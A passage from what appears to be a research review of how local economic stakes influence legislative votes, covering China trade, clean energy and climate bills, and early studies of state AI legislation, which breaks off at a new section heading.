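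The researchers assumed that members knew at least certain facts and that their forecasts were right on average, without having to list everything else members might have known. They used the import growth that actually occurred in place of the members' unseen forecasts. This introduces errors, but the shape of the voting model's probability curve determines which way the errors push the averages, so the calculation gives a range of possible weights for the local stake instead of a single estimate. If no weight fits the votes, either members did not know the assumed facts or the voting model is wrong. A wrong model should fail under every assumption about what members knew, and this one did not.

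In every period, the votes were consistent with members knowing at least their district's manufacturing share and its past import growth. Those two facts predict about 55% of the variation among districts in import growth over the next five years. The researchers could rule out that members foresaw this growth perfectly in 1993–1996 and 1997–2001, but not in 1990–1992. The test for 1990–1992 had less chance of ruling anything out because that period had the fewest votes, 1,232 compared with 2,564 in 1997–2001.

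A change in China's exports may explain why members' forecasts became worse. In the early 1990s China mostly sold simple goods that took a lot of labor to make, and its sales tended to grow fastest in the same industries for years. From 1994 that pattern weakened as China moved into more complex products. By the most important vote, in 2000, past import growth was less useful for predicting which towns would suffer next.

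Members gave local import competition only modest weight. A representative whose district was at the 75th percentile of expected import growth was roughly 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to support China's normal trade status than one at the 25th percentile. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on ideology, from relatively liberal to relatively conservative, raised support by 13 to 17 points. If the hardest-hit quarter of the House, about 109 members, had each been four points less likely to vote yes, there would have been about four fewer yes votes. The House made the status permanent by 237 to 197.

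The ideology scores may hide some local influence, as they would for the refinery district, though probably less here. If import shocks left members' votes on other bills unchanged, as Feigenbaum and Hall found, the shocks can't have altered the scores much. A district's long history as a factory town might still have altered them.

Members also differed widely around this average. Among Democrats, every weight that fit the votes was negative, so they were less likely to support China when they expected more imports. Among Republicans, the weights that fit the votes included zero, so they may not have responded to imports at all. Members who had won their last election by less than the median margin responded to imports, but those with larger margins showed no clear response. Long service made no consistent difference. Adding campaign contributions from businesses or unions to the model barely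 changed the estimates.

Democrats also seem to have known more. For the period after 1992, the researchers could rule out that Republicans were using even basic facts about past import growth. One likely reason for the difference is that Democrats had closer ties to labor unions, which circulated forecasts of job losses. In 2000, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, predicted that permanent trade status would eliminate 872,091 jobs within ten years. During that year's debate, Bill Pascrell, a New Jersey Democrat, told the House that his state would lose 23,000 jobs. Economists later estimated that trade with China eliminated 985,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011, which was close to the unions' numbers, although most economists in 2000 had expected smaller losses.

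Bombardini and colleagues then used their model to estimate how better information or different priorities would have changed the vote. Giving every member a perfect forecast would have changed the share of members voting in China's favor by less than 0.2 percentage points in any period. If every member had given imports the largest weight that was plausible for Democrats, support in 1997–2001 would have fallen from about 60% to between 17% and 33%. This case is extreme because it uses the far end of a wide range, but it suggests that members' priorities affected the outcome more than their ignorance did. The researchers answer the question in their title with "yes, but they did not give it substantial weight".

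Two further checks support the method. Import competition from China had no detectable effect on votes about the annual foreign aid budget, which it should not have affected. In similar votes on Vietnam's trade status, members again gave local imports a small weight.

### Elections and the kinds of jobs at risk

If members follow local stakes because they want to keep their seats, those stakes should influence their votes more as an election approaches. The Senate is a good test because only a third of its members face voters at each election, while the others have longer to wait. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2011) covers 29 House and Senate votes on major bills to liberalize trade between 1973 and 2005.

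Senators were more likely than House members to support these bills, but senators in the last two years of their terms voted much like the House, whose members always face an election within two years. Senators near the end of their terms were about 10 percentage points less likely to vote yes than newly elected colleagues voting on the same bill. The gap was similar when the researchers compared the same senator at different points in a term, so it doesn't come from differences between the senators who face election in different years. Hillary Clinton, for example, voted for four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and against two in the last two years.

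The effect disappeared among senators who had won their last election by a wide margin or had announced their retirement, which is strong evidence that fear of losing office caused it.

The local economy does not fully explain why senators became more protectionist before elections. Conconi and colleagues classified an industry as import-competing if the United States imported more of its goods than it exported, and then measured how many of a constituency's workers depended on such industries. Senators from export-oriented states also became more protectionist before elections, although the balance of local interests should have moved them toward free trade. One explanation, from Stigler's account, is that workers who expect to lose their jobs to imports have more reason to organize than workers who might gain from exports, even where the second group is larger. In separate work on "fast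 track" authority, which lets a president submit trade agreements for a yes-or-no vote without amendments, the same economists found that a House district's import and export interests did affect how its member voted.

These studies measure the local stake by industry, but imports can also threaten particular kinds of work. Erica Owen's 2017 study looked at offshorable jobs, which employers could move to another country. According to the summary of her results in *Agricultural Comparative Advantage and Legislators Support for Trade Agreements*, legislators from districts with many such jobs were more likely to oppose trade agreements. Her finding is the closest of the trade findings to AI exposure, because it concerns the tasks people do and the jobs they could lose. It is an association, though, and districts with many offshorable jobs may also differ in education or union strength.

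The same paper cites Michael Hiscox's work on how easily workers and capital can move between industries. When moving is hard, a steelworker and the owner of the steel mill both lose from imports and tend to want the same trade policy. The steelworker has less reason to defend steel if changing industries is easy. By that logic, a programmer who could easily find work at a bank has less reason than the owner of a software company to oppose a frontier-model bill.

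### When voters choose someone else

Autor and colleagues studied the second channel, the election of new members. They compared House districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of growth in Chinese import competition between 2002 and 2010, using the same kind of instrument as Feigenbaum and Hall. Over those years, the chance of electing a Republican rose about 12 percentage points more in the harder-hit district, but the Republican share of the vote hardly changed. The party seems to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide who wins, and lost them in safe districts.

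The Republican winners were mostly conservatives. By 2016, the harder-hit district was about 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Import competition helped conservative Republicans in counties with a non-Hispanic white majority, but in other counties it helped liberal Democrats, who gained about 21 points at the expense of moderates in their own party.

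The evidence for these shifts is weaker than for the change in trade votes. The gain for conservative Republicans is statistically significant only by a loose standard, and the researchers warn that splitting the counties by race increases the risk of a false positive. They describe their evidence overall as "strong though not definitive". They also aren't certain why economic losses would polarize districts. Residents may compete harder for shrinking public funds and divide along racial lines, or politicians may exploit divisive issues to bring out their core supporters.

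Timing explains much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the work of Feigenbaum and Hall, who saw no effect on reelection or party control. Through the 2008 election, Autor and colleagues also found almost no effect on which party won. The Republican gains appeared in 2010, when many candidates linked to the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, won seats. An earlier version of *Importing Political Polarization?* (2016) measured members' ideology by their roll-call votes and found that hard-hit districts moved away from the center because they elected more extreme members, not because sitting members became more extreme. That fits Feigenbaum and Hall's result that incumbents changed their trade votes and little else.

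Voters may elect members who don't vote as the local stake would predict. The Republican Party had supported free trade since the 1950s, yet it gained the most seats where imports had done the most damage. Autor and colleagues point out that members from both parties in hard-hit districts supported protectionist bills, so a Republican elected there may have been more protectionist than the party as a whole. But voters who replaced a moderate Democrat with a conservative Republican also changed their district's votes on health care, taxes and labor law.

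Voters reacted faster to the trade war of 2018. The Trump administration raised tariffs on imports, and China, the European Union and other trading partners retaliated against American exports. Farmers suffered most, and the government announced $12 billion in aid for them that summer. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) calculate that Republicans would have lost ten fewer House seats in that year's election without the trade war.

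In an earlier version of that study, the economists found that retaliation cost Republicans votes but that protection from imports won them none. Voters may punish losses more readily than they reward gains, which would help explain why senators from exporting states were also wary of trade bills. This asymmetry may not last, however, since later research on the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections found that areas with more tariff-protected industries moved toward Trump, although the tariffs had done little for local employment.

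### What carries over to AI

AI bills rarely offer legislators a choice as simple as the vote on China's trade status. A vote against that status was clearly a vote for the factories that competed with Chinese goods, and a member could name those factories. A data center moratorium comes closest, because a company and a county know which project it would stop. Most other AI bills have less obvious local losers. A frontier-model bill, for example, might burden one local software company and bring business to another. Office workers whose jobs AI may replace don't necessarily work in one place or industry, and few AI bills would protect those jobs.

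The trade effect is so small that a similar effect on AI votes would be hard to detect. To detect a four-point gap in support between two equally large groups of legislators in a chamber split about evenly, a researcher would need roughly 2,450 votes from each group. That is more than eleven full roll calls in the House, even if every vote counted as independent evidence. The China trade roll calls provided about 5,500 votes in total, and there is no comparable series of votes on AI bills. Local stakes could therefore influence AI votes as much as they influenced trade votes without any study being able to show it.

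Members also likely know less about the local effects of AI than they knew about those of imports in the early 1990s. AI has been moving into new tasks quickly, as China later moved into new products, and legislators often have to vote before anyone knows what a rule will cost. They will probably rely on simple facts, such as whether a large technology company employs people in the district or has announced a site there. If AI exposure has little connection with votes, the reason may only be that legislators didn't know how exposed their districts were. Better information could then change more votes on AI than it would have on China, where members already had a fair idea of the local effects.

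The source of the forecasts will also matter. Democrats learned about the likely effects of Chinese imports partly from unions. On AI, legislators hear job forecasts and cost estimates from trade associations, companies, unions and researchers, who disagree. Two legislators from similar districts may vote differently because they trust different estimates, and a researcher who measures only the district's economy would miss this.

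The findings on elections should carry over to AI bills more easily, because they depend less on the subject of the bill. Local stakes ought to matter most to legislators who won narrowly or will soon face voters. Many state senates elect only some of their members at a time, so researchers could use votes on contested AI bills to repeat the comparison of senators early and late in their terms. The local economy probably has less influence in the many state legislatures where most seats are safe.

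Cosponsorship could make up for some of the missing votes. *Local Labor Markets and Party Elite* (Hosek and Peritz 2021) records whether each House member cosponsored each trade bill introduced while the member served. Researchers could build the same record for AI bills. Such a record has a gap when a seat changes hands partway through a Congress, because nobody can tell whether the departing member or the replacement chose not to sign.

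Any effect of AI on which members voters elect will take longer to appear. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but Republican gains in districts hit hard by Chinese imports appeared only in 2010. If AI eliminates many jobs in some places, the AI votes of 2025 and 2026 came too early to show how voters there will respond. Those voters may also respond mainly by electing members who are further to the left or right on every subject, not just AI. A study that covered only AI bills and controlled for ideology scores would then attribute much of AI's political effect to ideology.

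## What do votes on climate and clean energy show?

The parties have taken opposite sides on climate and clean energy, so these votes show how much a local stake matters when it conflicts with party pressure. Votes on trade with China, by contrast, divided both parties, which made it easier for members to follow their districts. Some energy laws impose costs on particular places, as a frontier-model law would, and others pay companies to build there, as the CHIPS Act does.

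### Strip mining and the argument over ideology

In 1977 Congress required coal companies to restore the land they strip-mined. Much of the cost fell on coal states, so the Senate's votes on the law were a natural test of Stigler's theory. The economists Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan ran that test in *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984). They measured each senator's ideology with ratings from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress by their votes.

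Such a rating can reflect both a senator's own convictions and what people at home want. Coates's *Legislative voting and the economic theory of politics* describes how Kalt and Zupan, like other researchers of the time, tried to separate the two. They predicted each legislator's rating from the characteristics of the state and treated the unexplained part as the legislator's own ideology. Then they used both parts to predict votes on the bill. If legislators acted only for their constituents, the unexplained part should not have predicted votes. According to Coates, it did every time researchers tried this, and Kalt and Zupan concluded that both senators' convictions and the coal in their states mattered.

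That conclusion depends on how well the researchers described the state. If they left out something its voters care about, the unexplained part includes the influence of that concern, which then looks like the senator's conviction.

Coates also addresses the problem seen with the refinery district, where a score built from votes partly reflects the influence of local industry. The political scientists Jackson and Kingdon had pointed out this bias in ratings of the kind Kalt and Zupan used. Leaving ideology out also biases the results, so they doubted that anyone could estimate such models meaningfully.

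Coates is more hopeful. He argues that legislators lose support at home when they vote on conviction, and that this loss matters more in a close race. Researchers should therefore let the weight on local interests vary with how safe the seat is. The later trade studies fit this argument, as members who had won narrowly responded to Chinese imports, while those in safe seats showed no clear response.

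### Carbon emissions and the 2009 climate bill

In June 2009 the House passed a bill to cut greenhouse gas emissions 17% by 2020 through cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. The vote was 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. The Senate never voted on the bill.

Cragg, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon Geography*, used carbon emissions per resident to measure what each district stood to lose. They counted emissions where the fuel is burned, so a coal plant's carbon belongs to the district that hosts it even if its customers live elsewhere. In an earlier version of the study, Cragg and Kahn (2009) reported that the typical county with at least 25,000 residents emitted 3.3 tons of carbon per person, but the average was 7.7 tons because a few counties emit so much. They also cited an estimate that a price of $50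 per ton of carbon dioxide would make gasoline 26% more expensive and coal for power plants 384% more expensive.

Cragg and colleagues put emissions, household income and the member's ideology score into the kind of voting model described earlier. Doubling a district's emissions per person lowered the chance of a yes vote by 15 percentage points. Districts whose members voted no averaged 7.1 tons per person, a little less than double the 3.9 tons in districts whose members voted yes. Doubling household income raised the chance of a yes vote by 25 points, and a shift of one standard deviation toward conservative ideology lowered it by 60 points.

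Ideology mattered most, but part of its lead comes from the same measurement problem. In one earlier Congress, the ideology score's correlation with the League of Conservation Voters rating was −0.90, so the score nearly duplicates the member's environmental record. Conservative districts also tend to be poorer and to emit more, which makes the effects of ideology, income and emissions hard to separate.

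The source of a district's emissions also mattered. When the researchers added the share that came from industry, a high share clearly reduced support for the bill, and total emissions were no longer statistically significant. The share from power plants had no clear effect. Cragg and colleagues suggest that members may fear losing factory jobs to a carbon price, while electric utilities can pass the cost on to customers through rates that state regulators approve. This fits the argument that a small group with a lot to lose will organize and a large group of ratepayers will not.

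As a check, Cragg and colleagues ran the same analysis on the March 2010 health care vote, which should have nothing to do with carbon. If emissions had also predicted that vote, they would probably have been a proxy for some other trait of conservative districts. The estimate was not statistically significant, and the researchers took this as support for their result. But it was more than half as large as the estimate for the climate bill and less precise, so the check rules out very little.

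Votes on other measures gave mixed results. In 2007, a district's emissions predicted its representative's vote on a rule that would have made utilities get 15% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2020. Once the model included income, emissions did not predict votes on a nonbinding resolution endorsing limits on greenhouse gases, which is reasonable because such a resolution imposes no costs on any district. Emissions also did not predict votes on a renewable energy tax bill, which is harder to explain. In the Senate, members from high-emission states were more likely to oppose the main climate bill of 2008, but there was no clear link between emissions and votes on fuel economy standards for cars.

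Even a modest effect can matter in a close vote. Four changed votes would have defeated the 2009 bill, and Cragg and Kahn counted 15 House Democrats in the previous Congress who represented districts with above-median emissions and had more conservative records than the median member.

### Clean energy money in Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits to companies that built clean energy projects or made batteries, solar panels and similar goods, whereas the 2009 bill would have made carbon more expensive. No Republican voted for the 2022 law, as Reuters noted in *Republican US lawmakers voice support for IRA energy tax credits* (2025). Supporters hoped that businesses and workers who benefited from the new factories would defend the law, so that it would survive a change of government.

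The money went mostly to places that had elected Republicans. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, by Nathan Mariano of the University of California, Santa Barbara, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts their share at 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, a University of Oxford policy brief by Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), reports that $327 billion of the $421 billion in private spending that companies had announced by September 2024, or 78%, was in Republican districts. By either count, Republicans who voted to repeal the credits would be voting against investment in their own districts.

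Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2024, with a House majority of three seats. In January 2025 Mihan and Fankhauser tried to predict which House Republicans might resist a broad repeal. They scored each one on the clean energy investment in the district, how competitive the seat was, and the member's lifetime rating from the League of Conservation Voters. They named 32 members, 14 of whom had already signed an August 2024 letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the credits. The other 18 scored high enough to be plausible allies.

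Investment alone was a poor predictor of who spoke up. Only two of the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most money had signed the August letter. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, whose district ranked first with $12.8 billion, had not signed. Nearly all of the 25 held safe seats.

The same was true of the letter that 21 House Republicans sent to the chairman of the tax-writing committee in March 2025. Eighteen of the signers were on the Oxford list, but only the same two came from the 25 districts with the most investment. Another signer, Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania, held one of the most competitive seats in the country and had about $135 million of investment in his district, roughly a hundredth of Hudson's total. This suggests that, as in the trade studies, a local stake makes members speak up mainly when they also have reason to fear the next election.

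### From letters to votes

The 21 signers warned that "premature credit phase outs" would endanger projects that companies had already planned, and that repeal would raise electricity bills. In the letter, they did not promise to vote against anything. *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* (Siegel and Bikales 2025) reported that the group was warning it might oppose the party's budget bill. Two days later one signer, Buddy Carter of Georgia, told reporters that the credits were "not a red line" for him (Brugger 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*). Clean energy companies had promised 4,462 jobs in Carter's district.

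On May 1, 38 other House Republicans wrote to the same chairman calling for full repeal and complaining of "parochial interests". Only ten of them had projects funded under the law in their districts, as Inside Climate News reported in *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* (2025), and 28 came from districts at least ten points more Republican than the country. Members without projects had less to lose by demanding repeal, so the letters fit a local-stakes explanation better than the votes do. But districts without projects may differ in other ways, and some members signed despite having local projects. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, whose district had six projects and 1,933 promised jobs, signed because he objects to subsidies.

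The committee's draft kept the biofuel credits and gradually ended several others. Fourteen of the 21 signers issued a joint statement on May 14 (Office of Rep. Jen Kiggans, *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform*, 2025). They praised the committee for "reasonable phaseout schedules" on some credits (quoted in S&P Global, *Thirteen US House Republicans seek 'thoughtful' phaseout to clean energy tax credits*, 2025) and asked for a more measured approach to the rest. In the last days of bargaining, party leaders instead sped up the phaseouts to win over members who wanted deeper spending cuts.

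The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Thirteen of the 14 members who had signed the statement voted yes. The other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but supported the bill. Any one of the 13 could have defeated it by voting no. The spending hard-liners got more of what they wanted than the credits' defenders did, probably because party leaders believed that the hard-liners would vote no and the defenders would not.

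All 21 signers of the March letter voted yes when the House voted on the Senate's amended bill on July 3, according to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025). The only Republicans to vote no were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Fitzpatrick was the only one of the 32 members on the Oxford list to vote against the repeal. His district had no clean energy investment in Mihan and Fankhauser's data, but he had the best environmental rating of any House Republican, at 71%. His convictions, rather than his local economy, thus favored a no vote.

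The other members may still have given local investment some weight, because they were voting on a bill that also extended tax cuts, changed Medicaid, raised the tax credit for chip plants and, in its first House version, contained the ban on state AI laws. Don Bacon of Nebraska, one of the signers, told The New Republic that he had to judge the bill as a whole and that making the individual tax rates permanent came first. He also pointed to provisions he liked on nuclear power and biofuels. The votes show that these members cared less about the credits than about the rest of the bill and the favor of their party and President Trump, but they don't show how the members would have voted on the credits alone.

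### Little credit for the factories

One reason for the signers to give way is that voters were unlikely to punish them. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Bergquist and Shepherd compared the 2024 presidential vote in counties that had received new clean energy factories under President Biden with the vote in otherwise similar counties. In each of several versions of the comparison, the factories' estimated effect on support for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

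To find out why, Bergquist and Shepherd visited two communities where Ford was building battery plants. One plant, near Marshall in Calhoun County, Michigan, was supposed to create 1,700 jobs. The other, a joint project with Korea's SK On in Hardin County, Kentucky, was supposed to create 5,000, or one for every 22 residents. They interviewed local leaders, workers and union officials, who nearly all described the jobs as a major benefit. Most did not think the projects depended on federal money. They credited the states, which had paid for land, roads and incentives, and many were confident that Ford would continue even if Congress repealed the federal credits.

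Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the exception. They clearly saw the connection to federal policy, and one attributed Ford's support for apprenticeships to the 2022 law. These interviews can't establish what ordinary residents believed, because the researchers did not survey them. Democrats would also have had difficulty claiming credit for the plants, because Ford and SK On announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law existed, and both states had been trying to attract a carmaker to the sites for decades.

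Politicians did little to link the projects to the 2022 law. On the day of the Michigan announcement, both of the state's Democratic senators posted about the project, but only Debbie Stabenow connected it to the law, in a single post. The researchers found no other case of a federal legislator from either place doing so. Tim Walberg, the area's Republican representative, did not mention the announcement. In the following years, he and the Republicans representing the Kentucky site criticized electric vehicles and the federal policies behind them. Under Mayhew's theory, a member will claim credit for a local factory. The theory seems to need amending for cases where claiming credit would also mean praising the other party.

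Opponents organized faster than supporters. In the August 2024 primary for the Marshall Township board, three challengers ran against the incumbents' support for the plant and won by wide margins. They spoke for nearby residents who disliked what the plant would do to the area. Most future workers had not moved there yet, and few residents belonged to unions. No such campaign developed in Kentucky, perhaps because the state had bought the site more than twenty years earlier and no local official had a decision to defend.

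These findings resemble Hamel's on the New Deal, where voters rewarded direct public jobs but not subsidized private ones. They come from one presidential election, held while many of the factories were unfinished, so voters' loyalty might have grown with time. That will now be hard to test, because in December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicle batteries and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

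### A vote that solar factories did influence

Mariano's article is about a vote that went differently. The Biden administration had intervened in a trade investigation to block new tariffs on solar panels that Chinese companies might have been sending through other countries. In 2023 the House voted on a resolution to overturn that decision, so a yes vote was a vote for the tariffs. The tariffs would help U.S. panel factories by taxing their competitors' products, and would hurt developers and installers, who buy imported panels.

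The resolution passed 221–201 by Mariano's figures, although his party counts imply 202 votes against. Most Republicans voted for the tariffs and most Democrats against, but 12 of the 206 Democrats who voted and 8 of the 217 Republicans crossed over. Each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to vote for the tariffs, and Mariano found that the factories were crucial in explaining which Democrats defected. These Democrats publicly stressed protecting American solar manufacturing. The strength of solar developers in a district had no significant effect on votes, although the Republicans who crossed over also spoke of local solar businesses.

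The effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. About 6% of Democrats defected, so a Democrat with one solar factory at home might have had a 10 or 15% chance of defecting, and would still most likely have voted with the president. The estimate also depends on so few defectors that one or two of them deciding differently could have changed it a good deal.

Defecting also carried little risk, because Biden could veto the resolution, as he did. A Democrat could therefore vote to support a local factory without bringing the tariffs into force. The Republicans who wanted to keep the energy credits had no such protection in May 2025, when one switched vote would have defeated their president's main bill.

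### Does it matter whether an industry is divided?

Mariano offers two main reasons why local stakes mattered in the solar vote but not in the budget vote. First, members voted on the tariffs separately, whereas a member who wanted to save the tax credits had to hold up the party's whole agenda. Second, clean energy companies were divided over the tariffs, so a Republican could oppose them, and a Democrat support them, without appearing to side with the other party. He also notes that Republicans were more willing to protect local interests over tariffs on China than over the tax credits.

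A much older vote makes a good second test because senators voted separately on an amendment that divided the coal industry by region. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited sulfur dioxide from power plants, and many utilities met the limits by buying low-sulfur coal, much of it from western states. Mines in the Midwest and Appalachia, whose coal contained more sulfur, lost customers. In June 1977 Senator Howard Metzenbaum, an Ohio Democrat, proposed letting a governor, the president or the Environmental Protection Agency order a plant to meet the limits with local coal. The Senate adopted his amendment 45 to 44.

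Stanton, in *Regional Conflict and the Clean Air Act*, modeled the vote and found that the type of coal in a senator's home state and the senator's party were the best predictors. A senator's rating from the League of Conservation Voters made no clear difference. His simplest model, which uses only party and coal, implies these chances of a yes vote:

| | Low-sulfur coal state | No major coal deposits | High-sulfur coal state |
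|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 18% | 66% | 96% |
| Republican | 2% | 15% | 69% |

Representing a state with high-sulfur coal raised a Republican senator's chance of voting yes by 54 percentage points, about as much as being a Democrat did in a state without coal. The effect was far larger than in any of the House votes on trade or climate. The numbers for low-sulfur states are rough because there were only five. Stanton also counted Virginia, West Virginia and other Appalachian states as high-sulfur even though they have some low-sulfur coal, reasoning that their senators would fear western competition. A different classification might give a weaker result.

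This vote shows that local stakes can matter even when a defection could decide the outcome, since one changed vote would have reversed the result. It also supports Mariano's explanation, but it can't separate his two reasons, because the local coal amendment and the solar tariffs each combined a divided industry with a separate vote. The 2021 methane vote he mentions can't separate them either. Larger oil and gas companies supported regulating methane while others opposed it, and the question was also voted on by itself. Some Republicans voted with the Democrats or abstained.

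The 2009 climate bill got a separate floor vote but attracted only eight Republicans, so a separate vote is clearly not enough to win broad Republican support. The 2025 budget bill was a package, yet the credits for nuclear power and biofuels fared much better in it than those for wind and solar. Environmentalists are divided over nuclear power, and farm-state Republicans support biofuels, so a member could defend either without siding with Democrats. A divided or bipartisan group of supporters may therefore influence a package's text even when the final vote doesn't reflect it. This is an inference from two energy sources, and Republican leaders may simply have preferred those technologies.

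Party division has also deepened since the 1970s. Some of the difference between Stanton's result and the recent ones may exist only because senators broke with their parties more easily then, not because of the positions the industry took.

If Mariano is right, state legislatures are a better place than Congress to look for the influence of local stakes on AI bills. Most state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject, so state legislators usually vote on an AI bill without a tax cut attached. Local stakes should also have more influence on bills that divide technology companies than on bills that the whole industry opposes. Researchers should therefore record each company's position on a bill before counting its jobs as a stake for or against it.

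The difference between solar factories and solar developers also matters. A factory employs the same people in the same place for years, and the workers and the company share a clear interest in the bill. A developer's crews finish a project and move on. A union leader told Bergquist and Shepherd that construction workers are more loyal to their union, which finds them their next job, than to any one employer. Data centers create a lot of construction work but few permanent jobs, so their employment is more like that of solar farms than solar factories. Those jobs may win them less support from a legislator than the size of the investment suggests, and most of their support would have to come from the property tax revenue they generate.

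## What do studies of state AI bills find?

The main study of how state legislators vote on AI bills covers votes only through 2022, just before ChatGPT's release set off the current wave of legislation. It found that Republicans were less willing than Democrats to support consumer-protection AI bills, but it did not measure what legislators' districts produce. No study found by December 2026 links the industries in legislators' districts to their AI votes or the AI bills they sponsor. Other researchers have compared whole states, traced the history of particular bills or surveyed officials, and some of their results are indirect evidence about local economic stakes.

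### Party and the early votes

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, began with the NCSL's list of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states had enacted 27. They then looked up the roll calls on these bills, mostly on final passage, and collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 of them.

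Two people read the bills and sorted them into two groups. A bill counted as consumer protection if it mentioned safeguarding the public from misuse of AI, forbade illegal discrimination by AI systems or promoted equal opportunity. One example is a 2022 Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition. All other bills went into the second group, including a 2020 Utah bill that paired universities with companies on AI projects.

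The voting model included each legislator's party, ideology score, chamber and committee membership, along with economic figures for the state. On consumer-protection bills, it predicted a 99.8% chance of a yes vote from Democrats and 84% from Republicans. Ideology mattered in addition to party, with a gap of about 20 points between the most liberal and the most conservative legislators. Members of the committee that handled a bill were also more likely to support it. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference. With all the bills pooled, the party gap was about 5 points.

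Democrats voted yes 99.8% of the time, so their votes varied too little for local stakes to explain much, though those stakes may have shaped the bills before the final vote. Roughly one in six Republicans voted no. A study with district data could test whether those votes came from the districts with the most to lose.

The lack of a pattern in the second group is hard to interpret because the group mixes study commissions with subsidies for AI companies, and only the subsidies have clear local winners. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, separate the two. They identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills. A language model labeled each one as regulatory, promotional or procedural, and people checked the labels. About 62% were regulatory, a quarter were purely procedural, and only about one in eight promoted AI. Local stakes might well affect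 votes on the promotional bills, and the earlier study could have missed that effect.

Parinandi himself called the study "already dated" in *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast. Republican states have since taken up some kinds of consumer protection. Brennen notes that only California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed such laws or similar ones. Most Republicans in the early data were already voting for consumer-protection bills, so this is less of a reversal than it seems.

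### A formula that hides party-line votes

Parinandi and colleagues also asked whether AI votes were becoming more partisan. They gave each roll call a score for how differently the two parties voted and compared AI bills with all other bills. The formula in their article is:

Score = | ( |D yes − D no| − |R yes − R no| ) ÷ 2 |

Here "D yes" is the share of Democrats who voted yes, and so on. The vertical bars remove any minus sign. The inner bars cause a problem when every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no. Both inner terms then equal 1, so the score is 0, the same as for a bill that everyone supports.

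| Vote | Score by the printed formula | Score without the inner bars |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes yes | 0 | 0 |
| All Democrats yes, all Republicans no | 0 | 1 |
| All Democrats yes, Republicans split evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The inner bars are probably a printing error, because without them the formula gives the usual measure of party difference. If the researchers calculated the scores as printed, a higher score would mean only that one party was more united than the other.

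If Parinandi and colleagues used the usual measure of partisanship, AI votes started out less partisan than other votes and ended up more partisan. Their regression table shows the score for AI votes rising 0.079 a year faster than the score for other votes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it comes from about eight AI roll calls a year. The researchers say they have no strong theory of why the score rose faster for AI votes.

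### Unemployment and AI laws

In the second part of the same study, the researchers used 15 characteristics to predict whether a state would adopt its first AI law in a given year from 2017 on. States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt one, with each extra percentage point lowering the estimated odds by about 65%. Higher inflation was also associated with fewer adoptions. There was weaker evidence that states with large economies and states under full Democratic control adopted more. Income per person, education, the legislature's average ideology and the laws of neighboring states had no clear effect.

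Legislators also introduced fewer AI bills when unemployment and inflation were high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest lawmakers worried that voters who feared for their jobs might see any AI law as support for a technology that destroys jobs. This explanation concerns the mood of voters across the whole state, and the study has no data on what voters thought.

In some models, however, legislators were more likely to vote yes on AI bills when the economy was weak. Once the researchers accounted for the fact that votes on the same bill are not independent, this result remained statistically significant for all AI bills together but not for consumer-protection bills. The researchers suggest that legislators see AI bills as useful in hard times but put off adopting them until conditions improve. The pattern could also arise if leaders in a bad year bring only the politically safest AI bills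 to a vote, since fewer bills would then become law and those that reached the floor would pass more easily.

Both economic results are fragile. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short, and the model can't treat 2020 as an unusual year because it allows only for a steady trend over time. Inflation is a national figure, the same for every state, so its estimated effect comes from comparing a handful of years. The researchers also fitted 15 weights to at most 27 laws, so a couple of early or late adoptions could change the estimates a good deal.

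Even a solid result on unemployment would not measure a local stake in AI regulation. Layoffs at a car plant raise a state's unemployment rate without changing what the state would gain or lose from a rule on hiring software. The study's nearest measure of industry is the state's share of the national economy, which only indicates the size of the state's economy. The economic figures are also the same for every legislator in a state, so they cannot explain why two Republicans from that state voted differently on the same bill. The model already includes party, ideology and committee, so the main thing it lacks is a measure of each district's stake.

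Parinandi does expect local economies to matter. On the Niskanen podcast, he predicted that states would adapt AI policy to their own industries, with Michigan's reflecting advanced manufacturing and Colorado's reflecting tourism. He also said that consumer groups are the main force behind consumer-protection laws, and that large companies, including the big technology firms, are the force behind the rest. If he is right, researchers would need a separate measure of the local stake for each kind of bill, because the two have different organized supporters.

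### Which states propose AI bills

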